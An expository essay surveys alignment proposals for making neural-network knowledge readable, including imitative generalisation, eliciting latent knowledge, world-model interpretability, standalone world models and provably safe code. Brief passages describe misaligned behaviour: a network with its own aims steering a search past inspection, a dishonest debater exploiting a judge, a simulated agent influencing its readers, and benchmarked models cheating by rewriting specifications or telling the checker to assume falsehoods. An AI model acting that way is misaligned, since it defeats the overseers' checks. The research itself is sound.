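Many tasks need far more background than a person can read. Christiano imagines $z$ as a library that might run to trillions of words. Nobody could write that much, so a model would produce the pages on request. He doubts that plain running text would work and prefers a tree, in which a complex object at the top unpacks into slightly simpler ones, and so on until the objects at the bottom are simple enough for a person to read.

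Amplification and debate are two existing ideas meant to help people use such a library. In amplification, a person splits a question into smaller ones and passes them to models that imitate the person and can split the questions again. In debate, two models argue over a question, such as what to predict about $x$ if everything in $z$ is true, and a person judges. If $x$ is a photo of a husky, one debater might quote the entry on huskies and the other the entry on malamutes, and the judge would only have to read those two entries.

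Lukas Finnveden asked whether $z$ makes amplification and debate any safer, since the models could consult $D$ without it. Barnes replied that $z$ lets people get trustworthy answers to more questions in a reasonable number of steps. Some answers depend on lessons spread across the whole dataset, and a debate without $z$ might have to go through all of $D$ whenever such a question came up.

Judging the prior probability of a library looks harder than using the library, because the prior covers every statement at once. A thousand independent statements, each 99% certain, have a 0.004% chance of all being true. Real statements depend on each other, and Ngo said he had no idea, even in theory, how to assign a probability to so many connected claims. Barnes answered that people would have AI help and would only need to say whether a change makes the text more or less plausible. She wasn't sure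 how much of an obstacle the problem would be.

Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger took up the problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). *Notes on learning the prior* recounts that Irving hoped to work out the probability of a whole set of statements from judgements about a few at a time, which is how he thinks people judge a book. It then shows with a four-sided die that this can't work in general. A slightly stronger version of its example uses the statements "the roll was 1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "2 or 3". Each has a probability of 1/2, and any two are both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true. Changing the last statement to "1 or 4" leaves the probability of every single statement and every pair unchanged, but all three are now true whenever the roll is 1. A judge who only looked at pairs could not tell the consistent set from the contradictory one,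 and a dishonest debater could exploit that.

Irving commented that judgements about small groups of statements might capture enough for safety margins to cover the remaining gap. If they don't, he said, people would need a way to restrict a model to acting on knowledge they can interpret.

### Texts that mislead

A search that rewards good predictions may find texts that score well for the wrong reasons. Charlie Steiner suggested that $z$ might come to contain patterns, unlike anything a person would write, that pass information to the network imitating the reader. Christiano replied that this network's only task is to predict what a person would say after being given $z$, so it gains nothing from knowing more about the world than the person does. That is right if the imitation is accurate, but a text that baffles people and still leads the network to good predictions would score well until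 labellers saw it. The risk therefore depends heavily on how often labellers check the search in step 3.

A commenter called Chantiel raised a more basic problem. Christiano wants a better prior because he doesn't trust the one networks start with, but networks with that prior would help find the new one. If one of them had its own aims, it could steer the search towards a text that serves those aims and looks harmless under inspection. Chantiel could think of only two protections, that the network might be too weak to do this or that interpretability tools might catch it. Nobody in the thread replied. *Notes on learning the prior* similarly concludes that the method does not seem to do much about models that learn their own goals.

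### Good predictions in unfamiliar terms

Even an honest text might be useless for the questions people care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano then worked, argues this using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what the security camera will show, but its operators want to know whether the diamond is really there. A thief could leave a fake that looks real on camera.

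The report represents a person's picture of the world as a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities, with "diamond" and "robber" among them. Imitative generalisation looks for the change to this picture that most improves people's predictions of the video, with a penalty for changes they find improbable. In the worst case, the best new picture drops "diamond" and "robber". People could then predict every pixel and still be unable to tell whether anyone has stolen the diamond. It might be worse if the new picture kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning without anyone noticing.

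This problem doesn't arise with the dogs, because each example is labeled with the breed, which is what people want to know. The vault examples contain only what the camera recorded. The penalty for improbable changes helps, but enough data can outweigh it, as with the snow text.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* offers the partial reply that people could study the new picture directly and look for the part that corresponds to the diamond, and that the right match might be obvious once they found it. The report does not count this as a solution, because its goal is a procedure that works for any model. It also deliberately assumes the worst case, and acknowledges that AI systems may turn out to think mostly in familiar concepts. But Barnes wanted the method for supervising models that know more than people do, and the objection applies to exactly those models.

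### Knowledge that resists wording

People often recognise things they can't describe. Barnes notes that dog breeds are probably much easier to teach with pictures than with words, and that a text containing all of a vision model's knowledge about images would be extremely long. Diagrams might help with dogs, because people could rely mostly on their eyesight. She was much less sure how to help people follow instructions about protein folding.

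There is some evidence that people can absorb a network's knowledge without having it put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters something new from AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any person by playing against itself. Filan had pointed out that Go players learned from strong programs by watching them play, but Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's activations to choose what the grandmasters would study.

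They defined a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, meaning a list of coefficients that turns those activations into a single score. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero chose with a worse line from the same position, and looked for coefficients that gave the better line the higher score. They also required most of the coefficients to be zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), compares the search for meaningful new concepts to looking for a needle in a haystack, because there are so many possible internal representations.

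Schut and colleagues removed most of the unwanted candidate concepts by filtering for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they kept a concept only if it fitted the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than the patterns in human games.

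Four grandmasters then solved positions unaided, which gave a baseline. Next they studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, and finally they solved new positions. All four did better than their baseline.

Four players are too few to establish much. Even if the lessons had taught them nothing and each had been as likely to do better as worse the second time, all four would have improved in one case out of sixteen. Practice or an easier second set could also have raised the scores, and only a comparison group could separate those effects from learning. The study time was fixed, so the results don't show how much more the players might have learned with more time. The players were also among the best in the world, and a club player might have learned nothing from the same positions.

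The filters limit the conclusion further, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had managed to learn and that a short list of coefficients could express. Their improvement suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much. The study comes close to measuring the second term of Christiano's formula, how well people predict the right answer. But the grandmasters received example positions instead of a written $z$, so nobody had to judge whether a written theory of chess was plausible.

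### Annotated networks

Barnes also considers letting $z$ be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would run the network and read the notes. This could save a great deal of text, because a blind labeller could look up whether the parts for floppy ears and a fluffy coat were active instead of following instructions for calculating edges and textures pixel by pixel.

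The notes can still be wrong. Calling a snow detector a husky detector doesn't worsen predictions on $D$, because every husky there stands on snow. Barnes relies on the prior term to catch this error. Someone who saw that snow alone could activate the "husky" neuron, without ears or a tail, should find the notes implausible and score them lower.

About a year after his original post, Christiano moved in this direction too, writing that a competitive $z$ would have to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He now expected it to reflect the structure of the network people would otherwise have trained, and was less hopeful about using another model to write out that network's knowledge. Irving also thought this was a likely endpoint. *Notes on learning the prior* suggests that imitative generalisation may then reduce to microscope AI. The data term would still reward only good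 predictions, so whether the notes described the weights correctly would depend entirely on people's judgement of the prior.

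## A separate world model designed to be readable

Christiano's text $z$ may contain anything that helps people predict. A world model is a narrower target, because it represents the state of the world but not what to do about it. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes it as a miniature representation of reality inside an AI system, which the system can use to check decisions before acting. There are two proposals for extracting a world model. One is to read the model that a trained network already contains, and the other is to build a new one in a language people know.

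### When a network has a world model

Researchers use the phrase loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, set out to give it a testable meaning. Let $W$ be the world and $\alpha$ the observation that turns a state of the world into the network's input $X$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the input into activations $Z$, and the rest, $f_2$, turns those into the output $Y$. The activations contain a world model $M$ if there are functions $\varphi$ and $g$ that make this diagram commute, meaning that both routes from $W$ to $M$ give the same result:

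$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y\\ {\scriptstyle\alpha}\,\uparrow & & \downarrow\,{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi\;} & M & & \end{array} \qquad\qquad \varphi(w) = g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big)$$

The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that sees a living room through a camera. Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the west wall and 1 metre from the south wall. A person with a tape measure can go directly from the room to the floor plan by writing down (2, 1). This direct mapping is $\varphi$. The other route goes through the network. The camera turns the room into pixels, the first layers turn the pixels into activations, and $g$ turns the activations into two numbers. If both routes give the same coordinates wherever the robot goes, the activations contain a model of its position. With real networks the agreement is only approximate.

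The condition would be trivial if $g$ could be any function, such as a second vision system that computes the position from scratch. Li and colleagues therefore allow only simple functions, typically a weighted sum of the activations. They call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it from the input. A robot that received its coordinates from a radio beacon would fail this test. Some language models might fail it too, because the rough geographic information researchers have found in their activations is already partly present in counts of which words occur together. Li and colleagues also call a world model "emergent" only if no simple function can compute it from the output, which rules out a network built to output the position.

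As with Boix-Adserà's probes, a network can pass all these tests without using the model. A causal world model must also predict some aspect of the output. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found one in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. The neuron doesn't determine the next character, however. Li and colleagues think a model that determines the whole output may exist in networks trained on small artificial tasks, but they don't expect anyone to find one in ChatGPT.

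This definition concerns the network's internals. A program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table makes no mistakes, but by this definition it has no model of the game, just as the table of 100 sums contained no carrying. A network can also have a world model without relying on it entirely. One trained on move sequences from the board game Othello represents the board, and researchers can change its moves by editing that representation. But it also uses various brittle rules of thumb, so reading its board perfectly would explain only some of its moves.

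### Reading the model inside the network

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can reason about any subject as people do. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, an online essay from February 2023 or earlier, argues that tools for reading and editing an AGI's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values stayed opaque.

Training usually rewards something easier to measure than what people care about, as with the diamond and the camera. If developers could read the world model, they could find the variable that stands for the diamond, define the goal in terms of it, and retrain the AI to pursue that goal. They could also keep only the world model and train a new decision-making part on top of it, free of any aims the old one had picked up. With a better theory of planning, they might write that part by hand. If none of this worked, they could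 study the world model for new ideas, much as in microscope AI.

The plan depends on the world model being a distinct part of the network. The essay's main reason to expect this is that every other part has to use it. Consider an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two tasks never overlap, it can keep separate models for each. But if it argues with its opponent during the game, the opponent's moves reveal how they think, and a heated argument may distract them from the board. To exploit this, a planner needs both kinds of fact, and since nobody can say in advance which facts will matter, it needs access to all of them. That is much easier if they share a format. Researchers who worked out the format could then read the whole model without decoding each concept separately. According to the essay, an AI's habits and rules of thumb probably won't share a format in this way, because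 other parts only need their results.

The shared format also has to contain concepts that people recognise. The essay relies for this on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that efficient concepts are largely a feature of the world, so different minds that study it arrive at roughly the same ones.

It also cites the Gooder Regulator Theorem. Roughly, a system that must choose the best action across many possible tasks has to retain everything in its training data that bears on the choice. A self-driving car can discard data about planes overhead but not about rain clouds. This supports the claim that capable systems contain a lot of knowledge about the world, but not that the knowledge is in one place or easy to read. Information can be retained in a form that is hard to read, as it is in an encrypted file.

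The essay itself reports evidence against a unified model. Researchers used an editing method called ROME to change a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese also didn't carry over to particular cheeses. The essay suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified model, or that one only becomes useful at a higher level of ability. Both are possible, and these language models date from 2022 or earlier, but the prediction still has little direct support.

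One commenter objected that an AI may hold several rival models of the same facts. The essay had already pointed out that people can be sorted by country, profession or political movement, and that nobody can recover the concept of a mathematician from a classification by ethnicity. Several variables might then roughly match a human concept, each with a different weight in the AI's thinking, and training might leave out some ways of dividing up the world. The commenter concluded that developers can't just search a finished AI for a good goal and have to influence how it learns its model.

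The author agreed that an AI would learn only the distinctions it has a use for, and that "human values" might be as muddled as the commenter feared. But the author expected other targets, such as doing what the operator means, to be more concrete, and replied that if the problem were more widespread, the natural abstraction hypothesis would be false. The essay assumes that hypothesis, so the author identified the weak point without defending it. As another commenter noted, even a strong version of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural form, that the AI learned properly and that people can grasp. It is reasonable to hope that the concepts of trees and dogs meet these conditions, but less reasonable to hope this of the concepts on which a plan for alignment would depend. A mistake there would be serious, because a new planner built on the wrong variable would pursue the wrong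 thing.

### Building a readable model from scratch

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Thane Ruthenis, 2025) proposes an automated process that would produce a world model separate from any agent, written in symbols people can read rather than in the network's format. The model should contain enough knowledge to help with the dangers of AGI, such as a full method for interpreting neural networks or the science needed to enhance adult intelligence. It should also be safe to use and organized hierarchically so that readers can quickly find what they need. Ruthenis expects reading it to be like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook at once, which is hard but doesn't require any philosophical breakthroughs.

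The argument that a readable world model can exist starts from how people understand complex things. Human working memory holds only a few items, yet people understand biology by breaking bodies into organs, organs into tissues and tissues into cells, so that each step is simple given the ones before. Ruthenis infers that the world itself divides up this way.

Compression is then supposed to find the divisions. If $H$ is the number of bits needed on average to describe something, and $I$ the information that two things share, then

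$$H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - I(X;Y)$$

A description of similar things gets shorter if it states what they share only once. Suppose each of 100 oaks takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 800 of those bits are the same for every oak. Describing each oak separately takes 100,000 bits. Stating the shared 800 bits once, then adding 200 bits for each tree, takes 20,800. So a program that compresses data about forests well enough will end up with something like the concept of an oak.

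To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. In symbols, for a large dataset $D$,

$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \big\{\,|m|_{\text{Python}} \;:\; m \text{ outputs } D\,\big\}$$

where $|m|_{\text{Python}}$ is the length of the program $m$. Unlike Christiano's formula, this one doesn't ask a person to judge anything. It doesn't mention an original network either, so the result is even further from being an account of one.

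Python might be a poor language for describing the universe, in which case the shortest program would begin by defining a better one. Ruthenis argues that the shortest definition would be a chain of small steps, each simple given the one before. A reader could start anywhere, follow the definitions back to ordinary Python, and then work forward. The program could in principle contain a neural network instead, but it would have to spell out every weight, which would add to its length. If the world has the structure Ruthenis expects, a program like that can't be the shortest.

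Earlier attempts to have machines learn in symbols mostly failed. Ruthenis blames the search method, which moved from one symbolic structure to the next and got stuck, and proposes that only the result be symbolic, while the search could use neural networks. Any general programming language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter of fixed size, so Ruthenis expects readability to add only a fixed amount of computation. But that theorem concerns the length of programs and doesn't help find short ones. No algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data, so the agenda needs a good approximation that exploits the structure of real data.

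As of September 2025, Ruthenis had no experiments to report on this agenda. Ruthenis divided the work into three problems and considered the theory well developed for only one, learning a concept from many examples of the same kind. The other two are recognising a known concept in a new form and sorting raw data into examples of the same kind. Learning a concept requires sorted examples, but sorting them requires knowing the concept. Ruthenis hoped to finish in three to five years. The first risk to the project that Ruthenis listed on a funding page was that no easily specified process would recover a readable model.

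### Objections to the agenda

A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic search for programs that explain data, thought the plan needed a nearly complete solution to program induction. Ruthenis answered that the problem called for a radically different approach rather than improvements to existing methods, and that ideas from information theory and the study of natural abstractions might make it easier. The commenter wasn't persuaded and couldn't see what the radically different approach was.

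Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that a more powerful predictor has to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind, and people use it by looking up the page they want. This is a good, if limited, reply. The theorem limits how short a powerful model can be, but it doesn't rule out dividing the model into parts that people can look up separately.

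Steven Byrnes doubted that a world model could work without an agent. He argued that there is endless detail to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, and that only a system with goals can decide which facts are worth learning. Ruthenis suggested controlling the data and having human operators combine concepts when they need a new one. Another worry was that an accurate world model would include people and AI systems, and that a simulated agent clever enough to notice its situation might try to influence whoever reads the results. Ruthenis counts this among the main dangers and would start with data that contains no agents, since a model of physics or biology might be enough.

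One commenter also disputed Ruthenis's premise that people can read their own world models, thinking it false in most domains, at least for experts. The commenter argued that much of what good researchers know is taste they can't spell out. Ruthenis pointed in reply to everything people consciously know, including all of science and technology. The commenter answered that science is collective, so it can only accumulate steps that one person can explain to another, and that the leaps inside a single mind often can't be explained that way.

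The same commenter agreed that people would learn a great deal from a superhuman world model if they understood it as well as they understand their own. But it would also have to compete with ordinary AI. The commenter guessed, with huge uncertainty, that making a model readable would set it back about four generations of GPT, OpenAI's series of language models. A readable model from GPT-10 would then be about as useful as GPT-6. No measurement supports this number. If it is roughly right, the main problem is timing, because ordinary AI, four generations ahead, would already have created the problem that Ruthenis wants the readable model to solve.

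### Whether symbols are readable in themselves

The agenda assumes that people can read symbols but not weights, and much of the appeal of decision trees depends on the same assumption. The alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed it in 2022 in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a small causal diagram of the kind popularized by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery.

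The calculations in the diagram don't use the labels that make it look easy to understand. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the labels, the model would make the same calculations, but nobody could tell what it was about. For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its internal quantities correspond to in the world. A variable called "tree" needs as much checking as an unnamed neuron that seems to respond to trees. The name may even make the variable worse, because it makes people think they have already checked.

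Wentworth is right about labels, but the title makes a broader claim. One commenter suggested counting the unlabelled parameters. A probabilistic model that needs 5 is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. Another commenter argued that structure helps even without labels. Someone who discovered that a network was performing Bayesian inference on a large, unlabelled diagram would have made a lot of progress, and with a system built on such a diagram, we would know this from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument.

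A researcher in probabilistic programming offered existing programs as counterexamples to the idea that size alone makes symbolic models unreadable. The Unity game engine models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan models light, and GLEAMviz simulates the global spread of epidemics. Each is too complex for any one person to understand fully, yet far easier to interpret than a neural network. But people chose and named the variables in these programs as they wrote them. A process like the one Ruthenis wants would have to discover its own variables, including whatever a great physicist uses to sense which approach will work, and it is not clear who would name those.

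Even a short program with nothing left to label can be obscure. Modular addition is addition on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Small networks can learn to do it with Fourier transforms, which means turning numbers into waves. To add $a$ and $b$ on a clock with $p$ hours, such a network in effect gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$s(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\Big)$$

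for a few frequencies $k$, and picks the highest. It gets there from the sines and cosines of $a$ and $b$ separately, using the identity $\cos(u+v) = \cos u\cos v - \sin u\sin v$. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, the answer 2 scores $\cos(360°) = 1$, while its neighbour 3 scores $\cos(330°) \approx 0.87$. Adding more frequencies can widen the gap.

A programmer would write clock addition as `(a + b) % 12`. Translating the network's method into Python instead gives several lines of sines and cosines, and a reader without an explanation might take a long time to recognise a clock. A commenter raised this example against Wentworth, because training had produced an obscure method where a person would have written the plain one. The reply was that clock addition is unusual in needing no unlabelled parameters. A more realistic comparison would be between an image classifier with 100 million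 weights and 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python would be only somewhat easier to understand.

The example also shows that a program can be readable without being faithful to the network's mechanism. A faithful translation has to keep the waves. Ruthenis's compressor would discard them because `(a + b) % 12` is much shorter, and the result would be a readable account of clock arithmetic that doesn't explain how the network does it. The shortest program is also the clearest on this problem, but a commenter on the agenda observed that the shortest programs are sometimes the hardest to follow. Ruthenis agreed that part of the hope is that the universe is understandable enough for the compressor not to produce such programs.

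Even if no one can read a program, it is still easier to prove things about it than about a large set of weights.

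## Verified programs in place of the network

A computer can check a proof about a program even if nobody can read the program. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a plan for controlling AI on this fact. The plan would use neural networks only for learning. Once a network had learned something useful, its knowledge would be moved into ordinary code, which would replace the network after an AI system had proved that the code meets a specification.

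### From network to proof-carrying code

The plan has four steps:

1. Train a network to discover the knowledge and algorithms that a task needs.
2. People, with help from AI, write a specification, which is a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do.
3. An AI system turns the network's knowledge into code.
4. An AI system searches for a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple checking program verifies the proof.

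The result is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that can run only such code, first to protect nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, and later in AI chips.

They give up the network because the insides of language models look far too messy to verify. They expect to lose little, because the network's advantage is in training, where its error guides each step. A search through all possible Python programs gets no such guidance. After training, the network no longer has this advantage, and ordinary software can do the same parallel arithmetic.

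Finding a proof is hard because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Splitting the problem makes the search much smaller. For example, there are about a trillion strings of 40 binary symbols, but only about two million strings in two sets of length 20. Checking a proof is easy, and the checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is only about 300 lines of Python. People would therefore need to understand only the specification and the checker, and could leave the code and the proof to machines.

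Rudin's objection to surrogates doesn't apply to this plan, because people use the extracted program instead of the network. If the extraction loses some of the network's knowledge, the program will be less capable, but the proof about the program still holds.

Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to carry out step 3. A language model could write the code itself, much as a physicist who can predict how objects fall also writes down a law of gravity. Or a second AI could use mechanistic interpretability, which means working out the first model's algorithms from its weights and activations.

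### How MIPS extracts addition

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a small prototype of the second kind, with Tegmark as a co-author. Their program, MIPS, trains recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a few numbers in memory, called the hidden state:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = f(\mathbf{h}_{i-1}, \mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \mathbf{y}_i = g(\mathbf{h}_i)$$

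Here $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the $i$-th item, $\mathbf{h}_i$ the hidden state after reading it, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ the output. Both $f$ and $g$ are small networks.

One example task is adding two binary numbers. At each step the network receives one digit of each number, starting from the right, and has to output one digit of the sum. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right, and for this task a hidden state of two numbers is enough. Many sets of weights compute the same function, because a network can store its hidden state in stretched or rotated form and reverse the change when it reads the state back. MIPS then converts the weights to a simpler equivalent set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number.

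Next, MIPS collects the hidden states from many examples. For addition, 10,000 of them fall into four tight clusters, which two bits can label. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. One bit is the output digit and the other is the carry. In networks that store whole numbers, the clusters lie on a grid, and MIPS works out the spacing. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

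With labelled states, MIPS can write $f$ as a table that gives the next bits for every combination of current bits and digits. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. If $b$ is the carry and $c$ and $d$ are the two digits, it finds

$$\text{output} = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad \text{next carry} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } b+c+d>1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, or 11 and 01 in binary, the program starts with the right-hand digits, 1 and 1, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, which with the carry again give 0 and carry 1. Only the carry is left, so it writes 1. The result is 100, which is 4. MIPS puts the formulas into a loop and prints a Python program of a dozen lines.

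Tests on a limited set of sums can't always distinguish carrying from memorised answers, but MIPS can, because it finds the carry in the hidden state. Its program matches the network's state after each digit but may not match the steps inside $f$ and $g$, because MIPS replaces those with any formula that fits the table.

Michaud and colleagues translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proved that it adds correctly. The Dafny version is 113 lines long. As written, the proof covers pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. A computer could test all of the roughly one million pairs, but the same kind of argument can extend to numbers too long to test that way.

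### Results on 62 tasks

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks with lists of numbers, such as adding up the last five items or tracking the largest so far. They left out tasks their networks hadn't learned perfectly, so the score measures only extraction. MIPS solved 32 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30.

| Solved by | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both | 19 |
| MIPS only | 13 |
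| GPT-4 Turbo only | 11 |
| Neither | 19 |

GPT-4 had to guess each rule from short lists of examples, and it got three attempts. It failed on binary addition, which is a standard exercise when the task is known. Michaud and colleagues say the benchmark shows only that MIPS can solve some tasks a language model misses, not that MIPS is better than a language model. Results from an early 2024 model are also weak evidence of which tasks today's models would miss.

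MIPS's failures are more informative, because the networks had learned the tasks and short programs for them exist. MIPS extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, although the same carry rule works in all of them. It also extracted one for a running total modulo 3, but not modulo 4 to 8.

Some of MIPS's failures came from noise, because a few wrong entries in the table are enough to make a search for an exact formula fail, even where a person could see the pattern. Others came from networks that stored information in continuous numbers rather than separate states, for instance when finding the most frequent item in a list. Size may also matter, since all 32 successes came from networks with at most seven numbers in the hidden state, and MIPS failed on all five tasks that needed between 18 and 81.

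Some of the programs it did extract are hard to read. The one that adds up the last seven numbers includes the line `next_a = -a+d-f+g+480`.

Michaud and colleagues hoped to extend the method to transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and to automate the proofs. Other researchers have since derived programs from small transformers, and language models now write many proofs of the kind Michaud's team had to write by hand.

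### Vericoding

In Tegmark's later work, the AI writes the code itself. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, tested whether language models can do vericoding, which means writing a program and proving it correct when given only a formal specification. A proof checker examines each answer and returns any errors, and the model usually gets five attempts.

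One of the 12,504 specifications is again for binary addition. It defines which number a list of 0s and 1s stands for and requires the result to stand for the sum of the two inputs, but it leaves the method of addition up to the model.

The benchmark uses three languages. Dafny and Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, fill in many proof steps automatically, while Lean leaves more of them to the model.

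| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The models usually wrote a program but had more trouble with the proof. The binary addition task belongs to one of the hardest sets, which has 62 problems about large numbers. Together, the nine models solved 48% of that set in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

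Models have improved quickly since then. Bursuc and colleagues report that in about a year, success on an older benchmark, DafnyBench, rose from 68% for one model to 96% for several combined. The best single model reached 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that DafnyBench is also an easier test, because it supplies the program and the model only has to add the hints that the prover needs.

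*WybeCoder* (2026) reports that, on a small computing budget, a better verification method raised scores from 15% to 55% on *VERINA* (2025), a set of 189 programming problems in Lean. Its system also verified Heapsort, a sorting algorithm. *AlgoVeri* compares the three languages on the same 77 classic algorithms and finds a similar ranking, with 40.3% of problems solved in Dafny (by Gemini-3 Flash), 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

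By October 2026, the strongest models could solve nearly all the tasks they were given from one benchmark of software verification in Lean. According to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), AI agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of the 100 tasks tested, out of 500 in the full benchmark. The software around the model still made a large difference. At its low-effort setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 tasks with one set-up and 67 with another. In mathematics, four systems had perfect scores by the end of October on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which Epoch AI describes as a set of graduate-level problems whose proofs Lean checks.

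These results are encouraging for step 4, the search for proofs. They don't establish much about extraction, because most of the knowledge in these tasks is already in textbooks. The vericoding problems typically need fewer than 100 lines of code, and people already know how to solve them. The original proposal set out to extract knowledge that nobody knows how to write as an ordinary program, such as how to translate as well as a network does.

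### Does the extractable share grow with intelligence?

Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent systems can put a larger share of their own knowledge into an explicit form such as code. If he is right, advanced AI could do most of the extraction itself.

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal contains an early version of this idea. Many animals can predict how objects will move, but only humans have written down the laws of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro concluded from such cases that converting all of one's knowledge into code might take at least the intelligence of an AGI. If so, developers could count on the method only after building the AGI it was meant to make safe.

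The comparison with other species is weak evidence because it doesn't separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of writing, schools and thousands of years of shared work, which other animals also lack.

The rise in vericoding scores is weaker evidence than it seems. Let $K$ be everything a model knows and $E$ the part it can turn into working code. The conjecture is about $E/K$, but the benchmarks measure only part of $E$. Newer models know more, so $K$ has grown too. If $E$ doubled while $K$ tripled, a share of 30% would fall to 20%. The example of human experts suggests that this could happen. A grandmaster can explain far more about chess than a beginner can, but probably also has far more intuitions that are hard to explain.

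MIPS doesn't test the conjecture either. It did worse on networks with larger hidden states, but it is a fixed tool applied to a network from outside, while Tegmark's claim is about what a system can extract from itself.

A better test would use a skill for which nobody has written a good conventional program, such as judging a photograph or a position in Go. Researchers would have successive models write code for the skill, with no neural network in it, and compare the code's accuracy with each model's own. If the gap shrank from one generation to the next across many such skills, Tegmark's conjecture would look much more likely.

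### Wrong specifications and missing programs

A proof guarantees only what the specification requires. If a sorting program's specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list would pass. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. They also had to block ways for models to cheat, such as rewriting the specification or telling the checker to assume something false.

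Nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro reply that simpler specifications would still be very useful, such as one requiring that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. This is a good reason to verify security software, but it doesn't help much with knowledge that is hard to specify. For example, a complete specification of "correct translation" would have to contain much of the knowledge in a translation network.

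The specification could instead cover only what the program must never do, and leave the quality of its output to ordinary testing. A verified translator might still translate badly, but a proof could show that it never sends a user's text to anyone else. This would make the translator safer, but wouldn't stop it from giving dangerous advice.

Specifications can also become too complicated for people to check. The Dafny proof of binary addition includes the simple condition that the program's result equals ordinary addition. But a reader who wants to trust it also has to check the helper functions that convert between lists of digits and numbers. In a specification for a large AI system, such definitions could run to many pages, and Tegmark and Omohundro rely on people to understand them.

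Another problem is that much of what networks know may not be expressible as a short program, as interstice suspected of Go-playing programs. The MIPS tasks can't settle this, because Michaud's team chose tasks that simple algorithms can solve.

Tegmark and Omohundro answer that language models appear to contain recurring circuits and can sometimes be divided into modules, which is a reason to hope for some structure. They add that the code can be long, because people don't have to understand it. But the more the code resembles the weights, the less anyone gains by translating it, because a million lines of arithmetic on unexplained numbers could be as hard to verify as the original network.

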